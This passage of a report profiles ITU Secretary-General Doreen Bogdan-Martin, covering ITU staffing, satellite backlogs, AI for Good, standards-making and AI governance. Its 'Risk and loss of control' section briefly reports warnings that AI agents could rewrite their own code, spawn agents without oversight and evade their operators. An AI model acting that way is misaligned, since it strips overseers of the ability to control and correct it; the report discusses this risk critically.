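Staff had worries beyond AI. In September 2025, the ITU Staff Council (2025) reported that employees feared for their jobs and that consultants were doing staff work, and it complained of slow decisions on flexible working. The ITU's head of human resources later told governments that a new policy would limit consultants to short assignments and keep them out of staff functions. The ITU has also paid staff to leave voluntarily, though it approved only 15 of 47 applications in a recent round.

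By January 2026 the tone was warmer. ITU Staff Council (2026) welcomed plans for mentoring, better mental health support and open sessions with the elected officials, and offered to help run some of them. It still warned "against pursuing savings at the expense of staff".

### Satellites, cables and disaster alerts

The restraint on hiring caused particular problems in satellite work, where the ITU was already falling behind. The Radiocommunication Bureau has four months to process certain filings for new satellite systems, and an advisory group told the Council that the backlog had reached three times that limit. The main cause is the number of satellites. Staff were used to examining one satellite per filing, but in December 2025 the Bureau received filings for about 200,000 satellites, and another operator then said it would file for a million.

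Fees have not kept up either. Processing satellite filings cost CHF 19.4 million in 2023 and brought in CHF 10.6 million. Revenue fell to CHF 7.6 million in 2024, because operators were moving from high fixed orbits to systems that pay lower fees. Governments have been unable to agree on a new way to set fees.

Several governments objected in May 2026 to a hiring freeze that treated every part of the ITU alike. The head of the space department replied that only one type of filing was late. To catch up, the secretariat proposed spending some of the money saved in 2025 by not hiring on extra engineers and better software, although new engineers could need up to a year of training. Bogdan-Martin shares responsibility for the situation with the bureau's elected director and the governments that set the budget.

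Her own initiatives on infrastructure have mostly brought people together. She cites a Space Sustainability Forum, an online series on space technology called Space Connect, and a Submarine Cable Resilience Initiative, meant to help protect the undersea cables that carry Internet traffic between continents. She also led the ITU's part in Early Warnings for All, a UN effort to get disaster alerts to everyone. These are sensible uses of her office, but in her 2025 papers she gave no results for any of them, such as faster cable repairs or more people receiving alerts. She also didn't mention the crisis team she had promised in 2021.

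## What has she done and said about AI?

AI came into Bogdan-Martin's work late. The candidacy papers that Zhao circulated for her in September 2018 do not mention it, although the ITU had launched its AI for Good summit under Zhao the year before. She may well have worked on the summit, since her department ran the ITU's global conferences. But her CV omits the summit while including even a museum she created, and there is no good reason to credit her with founding the summit.

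In the statement the ITU published in 2021, she mentioned AI once, in a list of technologies the agency ought to understand. She also co-wrote an article that year on data and AI in digital health. By 2025, AI appeared throughout her programme. In papers the ITU circulated that November, she promised to "lead global dialogues on AI", widen access to computing power and skills, and give the ITU's own staff AI tools.

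Much of the change came from outside, and anyone in the job would have had to deal with AI. The Bucharest conference that first elected her Secretary-General also adopted Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before she took office. In her 2026 account to the ITU Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, she sorted the agency's AI work into solutions, skills and standards. She also noted that the ITU had asked for extra money for this work, so at least some of her plans depended on funds it did not yet have.

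### AI for Good and the AI Skills Coalition

AI for Good is an annual summit in Geneva where companies, researchers, governments and UN agencies show how they use AI on problems such as hunger and disease. It has also grown into a year-round network. Bogdan-Martin said the network had more than 60,000 members in 180 countries in *Together for AI for Good*, her keynote at the summit on 8 July 2026.

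The 2026 summit came right after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting that drew leaders from more than 160 countries. The ITU coordinated the dialogue with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. A new scientific panel on AI presented its first evidence there. The UN General Assembly had created both the dialogue and the panel in 2025. Helping to coordinate the dialogue gave Bogdan-Martin's agency a place in the UN's main discussion of how to govern AI. According to the ITU, the dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

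The AI for Good Global Commission also held its first meeting at the summit. Rwanda's President Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair the commission, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. The commissioners called for urgent action on trust, equal access and practical uses of AI. Salesforce sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, so Benioff has a commercial interest in AI. The commission can put pressure on governments and companies but has no authority over them.

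During Bogdan-Martin's first term, the ITU launched the AI Skills Coalition, an online training platform. In July 2026 she said the coalition had 70 partners and more than 200 courses in 13 languages. She did not say how many people had finished a course. The ITU is also working with Google and the musician will.i.am to train thousands of students and teachers in AI and robotics, starting in five countries. Students in more than 50 countries have built robots for an ITU competition since 2024.

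Seven weeks after the summit, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) listed her among its "Shapers". Most of the people listed under "Leaders" run companies. TIME probably chose Bogdan-Martin for the meetings she convenes, since she neither builds nor regulates AI.

### How does the ITU make an AI standard?

The ITU works with two other international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on the authenticity of multimedia, according to Scarabino's slides, *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026*. Authenticity standards can help people find out where a picture or video came from and whether someone used AI to make or alter it.

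Suppose a company has designed a signed record that accompanies a video and shows which camera or AI program produced it and any later changes. To make this an ITU standard, the company or a government would submit a proposal to a study group, one of the standing expert committees that write the agency's technical standards. If the group agreed to take on the work, its members would draft and revise a text, usually over several meetings.

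After that, a draft takes one of two routes. For most purely technical drafts, members have four weeks to comment, and the standard passes if nobody raises a point of substance. Drafts with consequences for policy or regulation take longer. The ITU asks governments whether the study group may consider the text for approval, and at least 70 percent of those that reply must agree. A single government can still block the text by opposing it at the meeting. A standard for marking AI-generated media could easily take this slower route, since some governments may want to make the marks compulsory.

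The ITU reported that in July 2026 a study group did not approve draft Q.5057, part of the ITU's series on signalling in networks. Consultation on the draft had begun with a circular on 1 April.

Even a standard that passes is only a "Recommendation", which companies can ignore unless a government writes it into law or a customer requires it in a contract. Many follow ITU standards anyway, because a phone or modem that doesn't work with other companies' equipment is hard to sell. That incentive is weaker for standards on marking media. A news agency may want to prove that its footage is real, but a forger gains by leaving the mark out. A good standard would therefore help honest publishers more than it would help people catch fakes.

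Bogdan-Martin's role is limited because she has no vote on the text, but she can argue for money and make the case publicly.

### Unequal access

Her public argument is mostly about who gets to use AI. In an interview for GZERO Media at the 2025 summit in Geneva (*AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin*), she said that "only 32 countries have meaningful compute capacity" and that 85 percent of countries had no AI strategy. The first figure is more worrying because a government can write a strategy in a few months, but data centres need money, power and chips.

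She took part in the opening of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the ITU called for AI's benefits to be shared worldwide (Okonji, 2026, *ITU Moves to Democratise Artificial Intelligence for Global Inclusivity*). In her July keynote, she said that developed countries were adopting AI more than twice as fast as developing ones.

Her best example in that speech was a hypothetical one about language. A pregnant woman asks a chatbot in English about her swollen legs, and it warns her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. Another woman asks the same question in Kiswahili and may get a different answer, or even be told not to worry. AI systems often do worse in languages with less training data, a problem that a faster connection would not fix. She praised Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos who built a speech recognition system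 for Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices.

### Risk and loss of control

Bogdan-Martin talks about AI's dangers and benefits together. In July 2026, she said that "the warnings around artificial intelligence are real" and that the opportunities are too, according to GZERO Media's *Building a safer more equitable AI future*. As an example of the benefits, she has pointed to AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system that had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins and whose makers gave the results away. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), she described this as the kind of AI future she wants.

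The harms she named in her keynote included lost jobs, security problems and rising electricity use. On electricity, the ITU announced that it and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference had launched a pledge on 16 November 2026 for governments, companies and others to run AI on low- or zero-emission power and take measurable steps to reduce its footprint. The pledge is voluntary, as are the ITU's standards.

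She has also spoken about the risk of humans losing control of AI. In the keynote, she said that AI agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She added that some warn the next AI system could be "the last one we are ever able to control", but she did not say whether she agreed or how likely she thought it was.

She answered that people must use their own agency. They should decide "whether, when, and how AI acts on our behalf", learn what AI is bad at, and refuse to hand over decisions that humans should make. She told the audience to shape AI rather than fear it.

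Her reply to the warning she had just quoted is weak. She argued that technology has agency only when humans decide to give it some, but people who fear losing control worry about systems that do things nobody decided on. Training and better judgement should reduce careless use, but they would not stop a capable system from evading its operators, and she proposed no limits on building one.

Her most concrete proposal was about identifying AI agents. She said agents already buy, sell and act for people in hospitals and banks, but "they don't have phone numbers, passports or ID numbers". The ITU is bringing experts together to write standards that would let people verify which agent they are dealing with. These standards would help against impersonation and could make it easier to find out who is responsible when something goes wrong, but they would not make the agents behave well.

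### Does she disagree with Washington?

In July 2025 Bogdan-Martin told the news agency AFP that the world urgently needed "a global approach" to regulating AI. Fragmented rules could deepen risks and inequalities, according to The Star's *Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation* (2025), which carried the interview. Dawn noted that President Trump had published an AI plan that same week aimed at much less regulation.

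In that plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House named the ITU among the international bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI. It complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome rules or had been influenced by Chinese companies. In September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI.

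The administration nominated her for a second term less than two months after Kratsios spoke, although she and the government appear to disagree about AI. The diplomatic note nominating her did not mention AI, and she did not mention regulating it in the statement sent with the note. In her 2026 keynote, she likewise relied on standards and individual responsibility.

In practice, the disagreement is smaller than the July interview suggests. Voluntary standards and a forum for discussion fall far short of centralised control, and Bogdan-Martin did not ask for the ITU to have such control in either the statement or the keynote. Some disagreement remains, because she thinks countries need a common framework and her agency helps run a UN dialogue on that subject. She also works for all 194 Member States, so she has reason to be vague about which country's approach she prefers.

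### Is the ITU the right place for AI standards?

Bogdan-Martin bases her case on who takes part and on the ITU's past work. She wants "all voices at the table, not just the loudest", and at the ITU even a poor country with no large AI company can bring a proposal to a study group.

In her keynote she also cited telephone numbers and digital certificates, which web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. The certificates are a good precedent for an ITU role in identifying AI agents, because they follow an ITU standard called X.509. But the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is outside the UN, adapted X.509 for the Internet, so the precedent doesn't show that the ITU could do the job alone.

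The Internet Society, another critic besides the Trump administration, objects to a wider ITU role in the Internet. Its objection could extend to AI, because AI agents work over the Internet and a system for identifying them could overlap with existing work on Internet identifiers.

Bogdan-Martin said at the opening of the Doha conference on 9 November 2026 that countries needed help with technologies that were advancing faster than institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). The ITU is one of those institutions. Its slower approval route gives governments time to object, which is valuable for a rule on telephone numbers that may last for decades, but AI agents could change a good deal between the first draft of a rule about them and the vote.

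The ITU therefore seems best suited to the parts of AI that resemble its older work, such as identifying agents and making systems work together. It has a much weaker case for deciding which AI models are safe enough to release, because that requires close access to the companies that build them and the power to block a release.

The public details of the Doha decisions fit that narrower role. CircleID reported that the priorities governments agreed for the next four years include AI standards for security and interoperability, and more technical expertise in developing countries. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) described AI as part of a wider expansion of the agency's agenda. Gibson wrote that these outcomes set the ITU's work programmes. Until the Final Acts are public, outsiders cannot tell whether governments widened the ITU's mandate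 on AI or simply renewed it.
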